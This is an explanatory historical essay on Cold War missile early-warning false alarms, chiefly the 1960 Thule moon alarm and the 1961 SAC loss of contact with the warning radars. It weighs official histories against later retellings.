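# False alarms in missile early warning, from the 1960 moonrise to the 1995 Norwegian rocket

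## How missile warning works and how a false alarm starts

An early-warning system is the chain of sensors, computers, communication links and command posts that detects a missile attack and reports it to the people who decide on a response. The United States and the Soviet Union both built large early-warning systems during the Cold War. Between 1960 and 1995, American and Russian systems had several false alarms, meaning warnings of attack when no attack was under way. Their causes included the moon, a broken telephone link, a test tape, a solar storm and a research rocket. None of these alarms led to a nuclear launch. The question is how much of the credit belongs to the judgment of the people on duty and how much to the design of their systems.

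### How much time a warning gives

American air-defense planners first asked for missile-warning radars in June 1955, but the Air Force shelved the idea because it would cost about $1.3 billion. In October 1957 the Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. A rocket that could launch a satellite could also carry a warhead to an American city, and within weeks the Air Force had revived the plan, as Ray recounts in *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official study for the Air Defense Command. The plan became the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), which had giant radars at Thule in Greenland, Clear in Alaska and Fylingdales in England. Soviet missiles bound for the United States would take the shortest route, over the Arctic, so the radars faced that way.

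Planners in the 1950s estimated that a land-based intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) would need 33 to 46 minutes to reach the United States. Under the early plans, BMEWS would give 15 to 37 minutes' warning. Later official estimates of the flight time were shorter. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (1980), two US senators who investigated a pair of false alarms, put it at about 30 minutes. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) can be launched much closer to its target. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) gives a flight time of 17 to 22 minutes for one aimed at Moscow. Detection, assessment and the launch procedure all take part of that time. Analysts cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020) estimate that a president who wanted to retaliate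 before the warheads landed would have less than 10 minutes to decide.

In the early 1960s, Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran American nuclear bombers and land-based missiles until 1992, kept half its B-52s on 15-minute ground alert. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975) reports that the whole alert force could take off in as little as 11 minutes. The minimum 15 minutes of warning was therefore enough to save the bombers, but it left only about four minutes for everyone between the radar and the runway to work out whether the warning was real. This gave SAC good reason to launch its bombers first and check afterwards, which it could do because bombers can be called back. Missiles cannot, so a false alarm is much more dangerous under launch on warning, the option of firing missiles after sensors report an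 attack but before warheads land.

### How a radar and a satellite detect a missile

A radar sends out radio pulses and picks up their echoes. An echo's delay gives the object's distance, and the beam's direction gives its bearing and height. The BMEWS search radars swept their beams from side to side at a fixed angle above the horizon, so each beam formed a radar fan, a thin sheet that a rising object had to cross. With two fans, one above the other, the radar could measure the object's position and speed twice on its way up. After its motor burns out, a missile coasts along an arc determined by gravity, so a computer can fit an arc to the two measurements and extend it to the ground. This gives the impact prediction, the place and time at which the missile would land. The planners expected the predicted place to be accurate to within 300 miles. The impact prediction also works as a check,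 since an object whose path never meets the ground is not an incoming warhead.

An infrared satellite detects the missile much earlier, by the heat of its motor, which burns only for the first few minutes of flight. According to the U.S. Space Force's *Defense Support Program Satellites*, the American satellites of that name orbit 22,300 miles up and pick out missile plumes against the Earth. Computers then compare the heat with signatures from earlier Soviet launches. The first Soviet warning satellites, called Oko ("eye"), could not pick out a flame against the Earth, so their designers put them in elongated orbits from which they viewed American missile fields at a grazing angle and could see a climbing missile against black space.

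A satellite gives the most warning time, but a radar gives a more accurate trajectory and so a better estimate of the size of the attack. American designers wanted data from both before anyone trusted a warning, a rule known as dual phenomenology. Satellites still detect the launch first, and ground radars then track the missile in mid-course, according to *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026).

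### From the sensor to the leaders

A 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, SAC's successor in nuclear matters, divides missile warning into three steps. Detection means picking out a launch from background noise and known satellites. Discrimination means working out whether the launch threatens anyone the United States wants to protect. Notification means sending the result to the command centers. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026) sets out the text, which the Nautilus Institute obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.

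NORAD, a joint American and Canadian command in Colorado, was the most important center for the first assessment of warning data during the Cold War. Three other command posts also followed events: SAC's in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and an alternate to the Pentagon center at Fort Ritchie in Maryland. By 1980, Hart and Goldwater found, the satellites and the newer Pave Paws radars, which watched for submarine missiles, sent their data straight to all four posts. BMEWS and the remaining sensors reported only to NORAD, which analyzed the data and passed on the results. For a submarine attack, SAC and the Pentagon could therefore compare two displays, one fed by the sensors and one by NORAD.

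If the data looked threatening or odd, the four posts followed a fixed procedure for conferring. A missile display conference brought together the duty officers and ended when NORAD's commander judged whether the data showed a threat to North America. If a threat seemed possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and began preliminary steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president, but as of October 1980 nobody had convened one.

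NORAD judged whether an attack was under way, and SAC prepared the response. Hart and Goldwater asked officials whether one commander might do both. Nobody objected to keeping the roles separate, but Hart and Goldwater noted that hardly anyone had formally studied the question.

The Soviet system had the same two layers, radars and satellites. Its first two warning radars, at Olenegorsk in the far north and Skrunda in Latvia, entered service in 1970, and the Oko satellites went on full combat duty in 1982. The satellites sent their pictures to a control station called Serpukhov-15, southwest of Moscow. As of 2026, Serpukhov-15 and an eastern center still process satellite data and pass them to a command center at Solnechnogorsk, according to the reference page *Early warning*. The General Staff and the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate the land-based missiles, have roughly the same roles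 that the Pentagon and SAC had on the American side. According to *Russia’s NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019), the president, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a briefcase terminal, the Cheget, and permission to use nuclear weapons requires codes from at least two of the three.

Ryabikhin, who served in the Soviet Air Force, writes that the designers of Oko at first planned a visual channel so that an operator could look at the pictures and help evaluate them, but later removed it. They argued that highly qualified specialists had written and tested the algorithm, whereas an operator had less training and was subject to emotion. The computer therefore raised the threat level by itself. The operator reported the warning over a separate channel and could argue there that it was an error. Hart and Goldwater wrote that in the American system trained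 people evaluated the data at every step and only people could order any action. Ryabikhin too regards the process as impossible without human involvement, so the difference is mainly in how far the Soviet designers and the two senators trusted operators to catch the machines' errors.

### Three ways to be wrong

A false alarm starts most naturally when the system misreads something real. In its November 1957 requirements for BMEWS, the Air Force asked for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena. It did not anticipate the moon, which set off the alarm at Thule in October 1960, days after the site began operating. Sunlight has caused similar trouble for warning satellites. Podvig mentions that the Oko system came close to generating a serious alarm in 1983. The later explanation was that its software could not properly handle reflections of the sun.

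Engineers can make false alarms rarer only by accepting some risk of missing a missile. The 2011 instruction that Hayes analyzes treats the rate of false reports as adjustable but states that the potential for them "can never be eliminated". It accepts more false reports in exchange for faster warning of short-range missiles in a war zone, but requires unambiguous warning of an attack on North America. Too many alarms also do harm, as the DEW Line, an Arctic chain of radars for detecting bombers, had shown in 1958. In a test that summer, one type of radar set off some 9,750 alarms, of which the evaluators judged 14 percent genuine. Clouds, ice and electronic interference were among the suspected causes of the false ones. Another type gave false alarms as often as four times a minute, and Wainstein and colleagues report that its operators lost confidence in it.

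A warning post can also go silent. An enemy might black out or destroy the radars before the main attack, and Wainstein and colleagues note that commanders could treat such a blackout as a possible sign of attack. This made it harder to surprise the United States. But it also meant that an ordinary breakdown could look like the start of a war, because a cut cable and a destroyed radar produce the same silence in Nebraska or Colorado. Fishing trawlers did sever BMEWS submarine cables. The designers had given each radar site at least two separate communication routes to Colorado, and NORAD later also began sending continuous messages to the other command posts so that everyone could tell whether the lines were working.

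That safeguard made another kind of error possible, in which a fault creates a signal that no sensor sent. The constant message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. At about 2:26 in the morning on June 3, 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine missiles on their way to the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. SAC's duty controller nevertheless sent the alert crews to their bombers and tankers to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed ICBMs, and after that the Pentagon's display showed submarine missiles. A faulty integrated circuit in NORAD's communications equipment was randomly replacing zeros with 2s. Three days later NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The error recurred, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

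NORAD could not check what it was sending because it had no display of its own outgoing messages. Afterwards it installed one and removed the missile numbers from the filler message. Before June 1980, SAC's duty officer had orders to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. SAC then required him, in most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with the data from the sensors before doing so.

### False alarm and near miss

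An event is a false alarm if there was a warning but no attack. Showing that it was also a near miss, meaning that it came close to causing the use of nuclear weapons, takes more evidence. One has to know whether the alarm reached people who could order a strike, whether they believed it, and what else would have had to happen before a launch.

By this standard, June 1980 looks like a false alarm and not much more. Crews sat in bombers with the engines running, and the flying command post of the US Pacific Command took off. But Hart and Goldwater learned from Air Force personnel that within minutes every command post had concluded that the data were wrong. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different posts were receiving different numbers. The senators concluded that "in no way can it be said" that the country had been close to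 nuclear war. Their account of those minutes depends partly on interviews with the Air Force, which the incident had just embarrassed. Their main argument is easier to check, since it rests on how many further steps senior civilian and military leaders would have had to take before an attack.

The senators were less comfortable with what happened after the posts decided that the data were false. There was "an air of confusion", and the senators wondered whether the same officers could have handled a real attack if stray data had come just before it. People who have learned to dismiss odd warnings may also dismiss a real one.

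The danger of a false alarm also depends on how the forces that receive it plan to respond. Podvig points out that a country relying on launch on warning needs almost automatic procedures and may have little or no time to recognize an error. But he doubts that a Soviet false alarm would have led to a launch. In a shorter article, *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch*, Podvig (2003) argues that Soviet commanders never made launch on warning their main option, because they expected hours or days of rising tension before any nuclear war and their warning system had gaps too large to support a quick launch. This is reasonable, but he infers intentions largely from equipment and doctrine. His argument is also less reassuring about an alarm in the middle of a crisis, when commanders would already believe that the period of tension had begun.

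### What the evidence is like

The records of these episodes are uneven. The Air Force's histories of the moon alarm draw on internal documents, but the Air Force also owned the radars. Press reports and later accounts describe the loss of contact with the radars in 1961. Command logs and unit histories from the Cuban missile crisis record what a post reported but give little detail on how the people there interpreted it. Scientists have reconstructed the solar storm of May 1967, and information about the Norwegian rocket of 1995 comes from testimony and calculations of its trajectory. Official counts of false warnings depend on what the counters chose to include, and risk models depend on the rates their makers assume. Experiments on how people treat automated warnings cannot reproduce the stakes of a nuclear war.

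The most important facts about each episode are what the system reported, how far the forces moved, and what stopped the alarm. The last is usually the hardest to attribute to either people or design. In June 1980 officers used their judgment to recognize the error, but they could do so quickly because engineers had given them a second display, fed directly by the sensors, that showed no missiles.

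## The 1960 moon alarm at Thule in the Air Force's own histories

When data from the Thule radars set off the highest alarm on October 5, 1960, nobody at NORAD could check them against another sensor. The other BMEWS sites, in Alaska and England, were unfinished, and infrared warning satellites were still experimental. By contrast, the officers who recognized the false data of June 1980 had a second display to look at.

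### The radar in its first week

Thule had four search antennas, each a fixed, curved screen 165 feet high and 400 feet wide. Each covered 40 degrees of the compass, for a combined arc of 160 degrees over northern Europe and north-central Asia. Each antenna produced two radar fans, at 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon, and swept both every few seconds. Ray gives an estimated range of 2,500 nautical miles. The Federation of American Scientists' reference page *Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS)* gives about 3,000 for the same model in Alaska.

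The planners had asked for three fans per antenna and three tracking radars at Thule. A tracking radar follows one object continuously, whereas the search radar detects it only as it crosses a fan, and Ray lists reducing the false alarm rate among the tracker's purposes. When the Defense Department capped the cost of the first two sites and the NORAD display at $822.7 million, the Air Force dropped the third fan and left the trackers out of the first phase. It approved a single tracker for Thule in August 1960, but construction ran from October to the following July, so NORAD did not yet have the equipment that might have identified the moon most easily.

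The site was also very new. Wainstein and colleagues, in an Institute for Defense Analyses study for the Pentagon, date its first operational capability to September 30, 1960. NORAD gives the same date in its historical summary for the first half of 1961, and Ray gives October 1. The Radio Corporation of America (RCA), the prime contractor, ran Thule with some 700 of its own people until January 1962, and in October 1960 it was still calibrating and testing the equipment. According to Ray, the site became "manually operable" on December 31 and automatically operable on January 30, 1961.

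The NORAD summary describes manual operation at the Alaskan site, which reached the same first stage in June 1961. Staff there read warnings out of the computer and sent them to Colorado by voice or teletype, and someone in Colorado entered them into the display by hand. If Thule worked the same way in its first week, several people handled the moon alarm before it appeared on a screen. Neither history confirms this, but Ray writes that the data links between Thule and NORAD were not complete until December.

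### Why the moon's echo looked like a missile's

The radar could detect the moon because the moon's size more than makes up for its distance. An echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, and the moon is more than 80 times as far away as the 2,500 nautical miles in Ray's estimate, so the same object at the moon's distance would return roughly 50 million times less energy. But the moon's face covers more than 3.5 million square miles, about a trillion times the area that a missile presents. Even if the surface reflects only a few percent of the pulse, the moon's echo would be roughly a thousand times stronger than that of a missile at the edge of the radar's range.

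The timing of the radar's pulses explains why an object as distant as the moon could appear close. A radar calculates distance from an echo's delay, so its designers have to assume which pulse caused the echo. ARMSNET's *AN/FPS-50*, an entry in an unsigned database of military equipment, gives the search radar's rate as 27 pulses a second. This is a weak source, but the figure fits the range of 3,000 nautical miles on the FAS page. At that rate, pulses are 37 thousandths of a second apart, which is almost exactly the time a pulse takes to travel that distance and back.

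An echo from a missile 2,500 nautical miles away takes about 31 milliseconds and arrives before the next pulse goes out. An echo from the moon takes about 2.56 seconds, and by then the transmitter has sent about 69 more pulses. If the equipment measures the echo's delay from the latest pulse, it reports a false object at most a few thousand miles away. The false object's reported distance depends on the moon's distance that evening. A change of about 1.5 percent in the moon's distance moves the false object across the radar's entire range, and the moon's distance varies by more than 10 percent over a month.

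The beam had swept on by the time the echo returned, so the echo must have entered either when the beam passed the same bearing again or through the weaker side lobes that surround any radar beam. Neither history discusses this.

The moon also stretches out the pulse it reflects. According to *Moon Bounce Elint*, a CIA article on intercepting radar signals that bounce off the moon, early researchers expected a rough sphere to return an echo first from its nearest point, then from a widening ring around it, and finally from the rim. The moon's radius is about 1,080 miles, so the rim's echo would arrive nearly 12 milliseconds after the first. The radar's pulse lasted only two milliseconds, according to ARMSNET. It is unknown how much of the faint later echo the receivers registered, but a single pulse could in principle have produced echoes at many apparent distances.

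In other respects the moon looked nothing like a missile. The Earth's rotation carries Thule toward the rising moon at about 240 miles an hour, while a missile that covers 5,000 miles in 30 minutes averages 10,000. A radar can measure such speeds from the Doppler effect, the change in an echo's frequency when an object approaches or recedes. *BMEWS - 510 Full Days* (McManus 1996), a memoir by a technician on Thule's tracking radar, says the angles, speeds and Doppler readings did not fit the computer's model of a real threat. The tracker did not exist until 1961, so McManus probably heard about the alarm from colleagues. But he knew the equipment, and his account agrees with the physics on this point.

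### What the two histories record

Ray gives the alarm one paragraph near the end of his study. The rising moon triggered alarm level five, the highest at the time, at NORAD's operations center. The system reported an object crossing the lower fan and, 20 minutes later, the upper one. No impact predictions followed, so the staff treated the alarm as false. Wainstein and colleagues write more briefly that moon echoes appeared in one of the fans and that the system misidentified them as a potential missile threat. They say both NORAD and SAC treated the alarm as false because the system predicted no impact points.

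The two accounts agree on the date, the cause and why the alarm was not believed, and neither mentions any movement of forces. They are not fully independent. Ray's footnote cites RCA's final report on the program and the Air Defense Command's half-yearly histories, so he was relying on the company that built the radar and the command that took it over. Wainstein and colleagues, writing in 1975, drew on Air Force histories elsewhere in the same chapter and may have done so here. Both documents were classified, so they were probably not written to calm the public, but even a sincere official summary can leave out embarrassing details. Neither account includes a log, names anyone involved or records how long the doubt lasted.

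SAC's agreement is also weaker corroboration than it appears. Its officers may have reached their own conclusion, but they were looking at what NORAD passed on, because Air Force headquarters had turned down a plan to send them Thule's data directly.

On this evidence, the lack of impact predictions stopped the alarm. The designers deserve some of the credit, since their computer could not fit an arc to the moon's path. But they had also allowed the alarm level to reach its maximum without a single predicted impact, so the system produced two contradictory results. The staff at NORAD had to decide which to believe, and they chose correctly after less than a week with the equipment.

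### The problem of the 20 minutes

Ray's interval of 20 minutes between the two fans is hard to reconcile with how slowly the moon rises over Greenland. The Earth's rotation makes the moon climb fastest when it is due east, at about 14.5 degrees an hour multiplied by the cosine of the latitude. Ray places the site 927 miles from the North Pole, a latitude of about 76.6 degrees, where the moon can climb no more than about 3.4 degrees an hour. The fans were 3.5 degrees apart, so the moon would take just over an hour to go from the middle of one to the middle of the other. In 20 minutes it would rise little more than one degree.

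The fans had some thickness, which narrows the gap. According to ARMSNET, the beam was about one degree high, and the moon is half a degree wide. The moon would therefore take about 35 minutes from leaving the lower fan to touching the next one with its upper edge. Its echo might also be strong enough to register at the faint margins of a beam, where a missile's would be lost, and that would shorten the interval further. So 20 minutes is possible if Ray counted from the last echo in the lower fan, although his sentence reads more naturally as a count from the first.

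Another possibility is that the 20 minutes in Ray's source was the time the echoes lasted in the lower fan, since the moon would take 18 minutes or more to climb through a single fan one degree thick. That would fit the account by Wainstein and colleagues, who mention only one fan. This is a guess, but it could be checked against the records cited in Ray's footnote.

The discrepancy makes little difference to whether the alarm was recognizable as false. An object that took 20 minutes to pass from one fan to the next was far too slow to be an ICBM. NORAD's staff did not have to wait that long, because a missile would have crossed the upper fan soon after the lower, and each minute without a second crossing made an attack less likely. Ray does not record when the alarm reached level five.

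### How the story grew

*Reader's Digest* published the story in 1961. Soon afterwards, *Time* told it in *Reaching for the Moon*, a profile of Brainerd Holmes, who had managed BMEWS for RCA and by then ran NASA's effort to land people on the moon. In *Time*'s version, "a frantic flap spread over the continent", and air bases waited for orders with bombers poised on the runways. Holmes, woken at home in New Jersey, listened to a description of the signals over the telephone and realized what they were.

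The time of moonrise does not fit easily with Holmes being in bed when he was called. The moon was just past full on October 5, and a full moon rises around sunset. By a rough calculation, it reached Thule's lower radar fan at about six in the evening local solar time, when it was mid-afternoon in Colorado and early evening in New Jersey. Holmes could have been in bed only if the call came hours after the alarm. That is possible, because NORAD could stand down once it knew the alarm was false, without knowing the cause, and Holmes may have worked out the cause later that night.

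The bombers on the runways may be accurate without meaning much, since SAC kept many of them on ground alert on ordinary days too.

Other retellings describe a much larger military response. Det danske Fredsakademi's *Kronologi over fredssagen og international politik 5 Oktober 1960*, a Danish chronology of the peace movement, reproduces a passage from Marc Ian Barasch's *The Little Black Book of Atomic War*. In it, aircraft scramble, crews fuel missiles, and an officer recalls that "Fingers were definitely placed on buttons." After 20 minutes someone realizes that the radar has been picking up its own signals reflected from the moon. The passage places the alarm in the afternoon, which fits Colorado time, and its 20 minutes may be Ray's figure with a different meaning. But it calls the Greenland radar White Alice, which was a communications network in Alaska. That error makes it weak evidence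 that anyone fueled missiles, and nothing in the two histories supports the claim.

The reported number of missiles varies even more. Wainstein and colleagues mention only a potential missile threat. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* gives dozens of missiles, the blog Commonplace Facts (2025) gives nearly a thousand, and McManus writes of thousands of threat warnings. These figures may not all count the same thing. The moon stayed in a fan for at least a quarter of an hour, and the beams swept past every few seconds, so the radar could have registered several hundred detections. If the smeared echo also appeared at several distances, the total could have run into the thousands. McManus's figure is therefore credible as a count of radar returns, but nothing in the histories supports any of these figures as a count of missiles that NORAD believed to be in flight.

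The claim that the computers reported an attack with 99.9 percent certainty has similarly weak support. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright 2015), an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists, repeats it without a source, and neither history gives a probability. Level five may have been defined in terms of confidence, and someone retelling the story could have turned that into a percentage, but no document in the public record cited here shows this. Gulf News, crediting the same organization, reports that the alarm pushed NORAD to its maximum alert level. This seems to confuse two scales. The alarm level described the strength of the warning, while defense conditions, or DEFCONs, described the readiness of American forces, from five (lowest) to one (highest).

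The best-known detail involves Air Marshal Roy Slemon, the Canadian deputy commander of NORAD. In the popular story, he asks where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev is and learns that he is in New York. In Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, Slemon calls off the alert because he reasons that the Soviets would not launch a massive strike on their own leader. Khrushchev was in New York that week for the United Nations General Assembly. The exchange is compatible with the histories, since an officer could have noticed the missing impact predictions and asked about Khrushchev within the same minute. But the histories do not support the idea that the question settled the matter. It would also have been a worrying way to settle it, because Khrushchev was usually in Moscow.

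McManus adds that the doors of Cheyenne Mountain stayed locked for several hours. In 1960, however, NORAD's operations center was a windowless three-story building at Ent Air Force Base in Colorado Springs, and the Cheyenne Mountain bunker it later moved into was still being planned. Someone may have correctly remembered hours of uncertainty but misremembered where they happened.

Accounts of the mood differ too. Wright notes that in some the staff calmly check the system, while in others there is a sense of panic. In Scripps News' *That One Time The Moon Nearly Sparked Nuclear War*, NORAD had to confirm the alerts before contacting President Eisenhower. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) gives a calmer account, in which officials quickly understood the report to be false, but it relies on the study by Wainstein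 and colleagues and so is not independent evidence. Some confusion would be unsurprising in a command with a week-old radar and a warning of nuclear attack, but none of the retellings offers evidence that anyone able to order a strike believed the warning.

### The fix, and the next false alarms

Ray calls the remedy a permanent fix that kept the moon's echoes out of the computer. Wainstein and colleagues describe it as improved "gating", or filtering unwanted signals out of a radar's data. Wright says it took a few weeks. According to McManus, RCA's engineers used a device called the Moon Gater, which shifted the receivers' frequency every second and a half. A missile's echo returned within a small fraction of a second, almost always before the next shift. The moon's echo took two and a half seconds, and by then the receiver had changed frequency.

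His description is probably simplified. The transmitters must have shifted as well, or the receivers would have missed missiles along with the moon. There were presumably at least three frequencies, because with only two, many of the moon's echoes would have arrived just as the radar returned to the original frequency. The receivers ran slightly out of tune while the device was on, and warning lights in the control rooms routinely turned yellow. Operators therefore switched it on only when somebody had used an astronomical table to forecast a moonrise in one of the radar's sectors.

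The designers had the means to foresee this. Army engineers had bounced radar signals off the moon in 1946. A prototype of the BMEWS radar had operated in Trinidad since February 1959, and the FAS page lists missiles, satellites and meteors, but not the moon, among the objects on which it gathered data. Trinidad is close to the equator, where the moon climbs about four times as fast as at Thule and spends only a few minutes in a fan. Echoes from the moon would have been easier to overlook there, though there is no record of whether anyone saw any.

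The next false alarms came from electrical interference at the site, which produced reports of objects in a single fan. Investigators traced it to the engines of vehicles driving near the antennas and to the signal generators that technicians used to service the receivers. The Air Force had suppression kits fitted to vehicles allowed in the area and confined the generators to screened rooms. Ray writes that these reports caused no undue action at NORAD, because a real missile would have crossed both fans. By then the staff could also use this test to rule out the moon.

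That test failed with satellites. By 1961 enough satellites and rocket fragments were in orbit to set off alarms in both fans at Thule and Clear. They were also harder for the computer to handle than the moon, because a satellite in low orbit moves only a little faster than an ICBM after its motor burns out. A small error in either measurement could determine whether the calculated path circled the Earth or hit the ground.

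In July 1961 the Air Force installed a modification at both sites that stopped satellite data from generating alarms. Ray does not explain how it worked. The NORAD summary shows that in June 1961 the command had moved the military's satellite tracking center to its own base in Colorado. The center's computer used observations from the sensors to calculate orbits and issued bulletins on where each object would appear. With such a list, a warning system can predict the arrival of a known satellite, as its operators did with the moon, but a newly launched satellite was not listed until a sensor had seen it.

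## The 1961 loss of contact with the warning radars in press reports and later accounts

In late November 1961, it seemed to officers at SAC that the warning radars had stopped reporting. The repairs of 1960 and 1961 dealt with the opposite problem, radars that reported too much. The earliest public account is Richard Fryklund's *4-Minute Nightmare*, a front-page story in the *Washington Star* of April 1, 1962.

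### Four minutes in Omaha

At 5 a.m. in SAC's underground headquarters near Omaha, Nebraska, lights on a signal board showed that something had gone wrong with BMEWS. The officers knew that an enemy might destroy the radars as the first move of an attack. They told SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, and tried to check with the Air Defense Command in Colorado Springs, where NORAD also had its headquarters, but the lines were dead.

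Fryklund writes that a Soviet attack seemed unlikely. The Berlin crisis was at its peak, but American intelligence had no reports of Soviet preparations for a strike and judged that the Soviet Union had only enough missiles and bombers to damage the United States and bring about its own destruction. An equipment failure seemed just as unlikely, because SAC had so many duplicate circuits that in theory nothing could cut off BMEWS and Colorado Springs at the same moment.

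Without waiting for an answer, Power used a red telephone connected to every SAC base to order all the alert bombers to taxi to the runways and be ready to take off. Crews ran to planes already loaded with hydrogen bombs, while Power's staff prepared for war and looked for a defect in their own communications equipment.

After slightly more than four minutes the lines came back. BMEWS was unharmed and nobody had attacked Colorado Springs. As a precaution, SAC let the bombers keep moving, and 12.5 minutes after Power's first order the whole alert force, half of SAC's bombers, was waiting to take off. Power then sent the crews back to routine alert. Since he gave the first order while the lines were down, the bombers must have kept moving for about eight of those 12.5 minutes after SAC knew there was no attack.

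### Where the lines met

The Pentagon blamed the failure on a design mistake. The backup lines all ran together at one point, where the trouble occurred. By the time Fryklund's story appeared, SAC had separated them.

Each radar site had two routes to Colorado, but all four ended in Colorado Springs. One of Thule's, as Ray describes it, ran through 1,950 miles of submarine cable to Newfoundland and then through New York, Georgia and Texas by microwave relay, a chain of towers that pass signals along in narrow radio beams. The other, in full use only since September 15, 1961, bounced radio signals off the lower atmosphere to Baffin Island and on to Labrador. Data from Clear in Alaska traveled either down through western Canada and Montana or by undersea cable to Washington State and then through California. SAC depended on NORAD in Colorado Springs for its radar data, so a single break near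 there could disable both the radar display and the telephones in Omaha, which seemed to the officers to be two pieces of evidence for an attack.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables or misleads several supposedly independent parts at once. Suppose, for illustration, that each of four lines is dead for one minute in every thousand. If the lines are independent, all four will be dead together for about one minute in two million years. Now suppose that all four pass through a single relay station that fails for one minute in every hundred thousand. SAC will then lose all four for about five minutes a year, and a fifth line through the same station would not reduce that time.

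A hidden common cause also makes a breakdown look more like an attack. An officer who accepts the two-million-year figure has almost ruled out an accident, so he has to treat total silence as near proof of an attack. If he knew about the relay station, he would expect a few minutes of silence every year and would telephone the repairmen first. SAC's officers did not know that the lines met, but they still kept looking for a fault, perhaps because the intelligence reports gave them a reason to doubt an attack.

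### How good the story is

Officials kept the incident secret for about four months. According to Fryklund, the Pentagon feared that people would wrongly think the country had gone to the brink of war over an error, and SAC wanted to fix the fault before an enemy could exploit it. When officials released the story, they presented it as good news. President Kennedy had ordered SAC to keep half its bombers on 15-minute alert, up from the one-third planned under Eisenhower, and some SAC officers had thought this impossible. The unplanned test showed that SAC could beat the target by 2.5 minutes.

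Fryklund seems to have relied almost entirely on SAC and the Pentagon. The embarrassing parts of his story are therefore the most credible, since neither had any reason to invent a design mistake or dead lines to its own warning center. His claim that any one of several layers of checks would have stopped an attack is weaker, because it concerns steps that nobody had to take. Ray's official history covers other early faults, such as electrical arcing in the radars' switches, but does not mention the blackout, perhaps because he regarded it as a fault in the telephone network and not in BMEWS. The main facts therefore rest on one newspaper report.

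Later writers have added a date, a place and a cause. Fryklund wrote only "late last fall", but Chiles (2014), in *DEFCON Diaries*, gives November 24 and calls the episode the Black Forest Incident, after the road near Colorado Springs where the relay station stood. Chiles, who writes about the history of technology, blames a telephone technician's error. Mental Floss' *7 Close Calls in the Nuclear Age* attributes the failure to an overheated motor at the relay station, and the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Threatening Coincidence* attributes it to an AT&T switch. These versions could all be partly true, since a technician could have caused a motor to overheat in a station that AT&T ran. But none of the three writers cites a document for the cause, which the Pentagon refused to publish in 1962, and only the single meeting point has a contemporary source.

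Mental Floss and the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung both write that SAC lost contact with three radar sites, which Mental Floss places in England, Greenland and Alaska. This cannot be right, because the English station, Fylingdales, was still under construction and did not begin operating until September 1963. Only Thule and Clear were working in 1961, so SAC could have lost contact with at most two sites, the number Fryklund gives. Later writers probably assumed that the finished network had existed from the start.

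The most dramatic addition to the story comes from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, which says that only direct communication between an American bomber and one of the radar sites averted a response. Fryklund mentions no bomber, and in his account the lines came back before one would have been needed. Chiles writes, less specifically, that SAC used short-wave radio to establish that there had been no attack, which is more compatible with Fryklund's account.

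SAC did later keep a B-52 near Thule to watch the base. Chrome Dome, Power's program of keeping armed bombers constantly in the air, ran mainly from 1961 to 1968, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome*. The declassified file on the flights that watched the Thule radar, in the University of Toronto Library's *Hard Head* (1962), begins on January 26, 1962, two months after the blackout. A bomber could have been there earlier, but the dates fit equally well with SAC starting the watch because of the blackout and later writers mistakenly placing the bomber in the incident itself.

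### What kept the bombers on the ground

No bomber took off during the four minutes because Power ordered the crews to taxi and wait. Fryklund notes that if he had ordered them to scramble, almost all the bombers could have been in the air by the time they had lined up. Taxiing made sense whether or not there was an attack, because it shortened the time the bombers would need to escape without committing anyone to anything.

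The lines came back long before the last crews were in position, which removed the reason to go further. If the break had lasted 15 minutes, Power would have had to decide whether to launch the bombers or risk losing them on the ground. There is no evidence of what he would have done.

Fryklund emphasizes that the bombers could have been recalled, but this had no part in the outcome because none took off. By his account, bombers in flight would have turned back unless they received a further order to proceed, and the country's leaders would have had at least two hours to check the alarm before sending that order. This would have been a strong safeguard against the kind of fault that occurred, since dead lines would have brought the bombers home, even though the same silence from the radars made officers in Omaha consider that the war had begun. Power's judgment deserves credit for the restraint,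 but he had a restrained option only because SAC's bombers could move in stages. The design of the communications had caused the alarm.

### A system to tell a destroyed site from a silent one

The Air Force was already paying for a system that could have helped. Western Union, the telegraph company, had begun designing the Bomb Alarm System in 1959, and the Air Force wanted it to report nuclear explosions at American cities, bases and warning radars. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Atomic Bomb Alarm*, one purpose was to help leaders avoid launching missiles by mistake. The museum dates the system from 1961, but NORAD's history for the second half of 1962 has it operational only from September 1 of that year, nine months after the blackout, with sensors at 98 places in the continental United States and at Thule and Clear.

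A nuclear explosion produces two flashes. The first lasts about a thousandth of a second, until the glowing shock wave blocks the light, and the second appears when the shock wave thins out. *Bomb Alarm System* (2022), a detailed post on the technology blog Computers Are Bad, explains how the sensors used this pattern, which lightning and sunlight do not follow. Three sensors, mostly on telephone poles, surrounded each target about 11 miles from its center. Each had photocells and a circuit that detected a pulse about as bright as the sun, rising and fading within a few hundredths of a second, and then a slower second pulse within one second.

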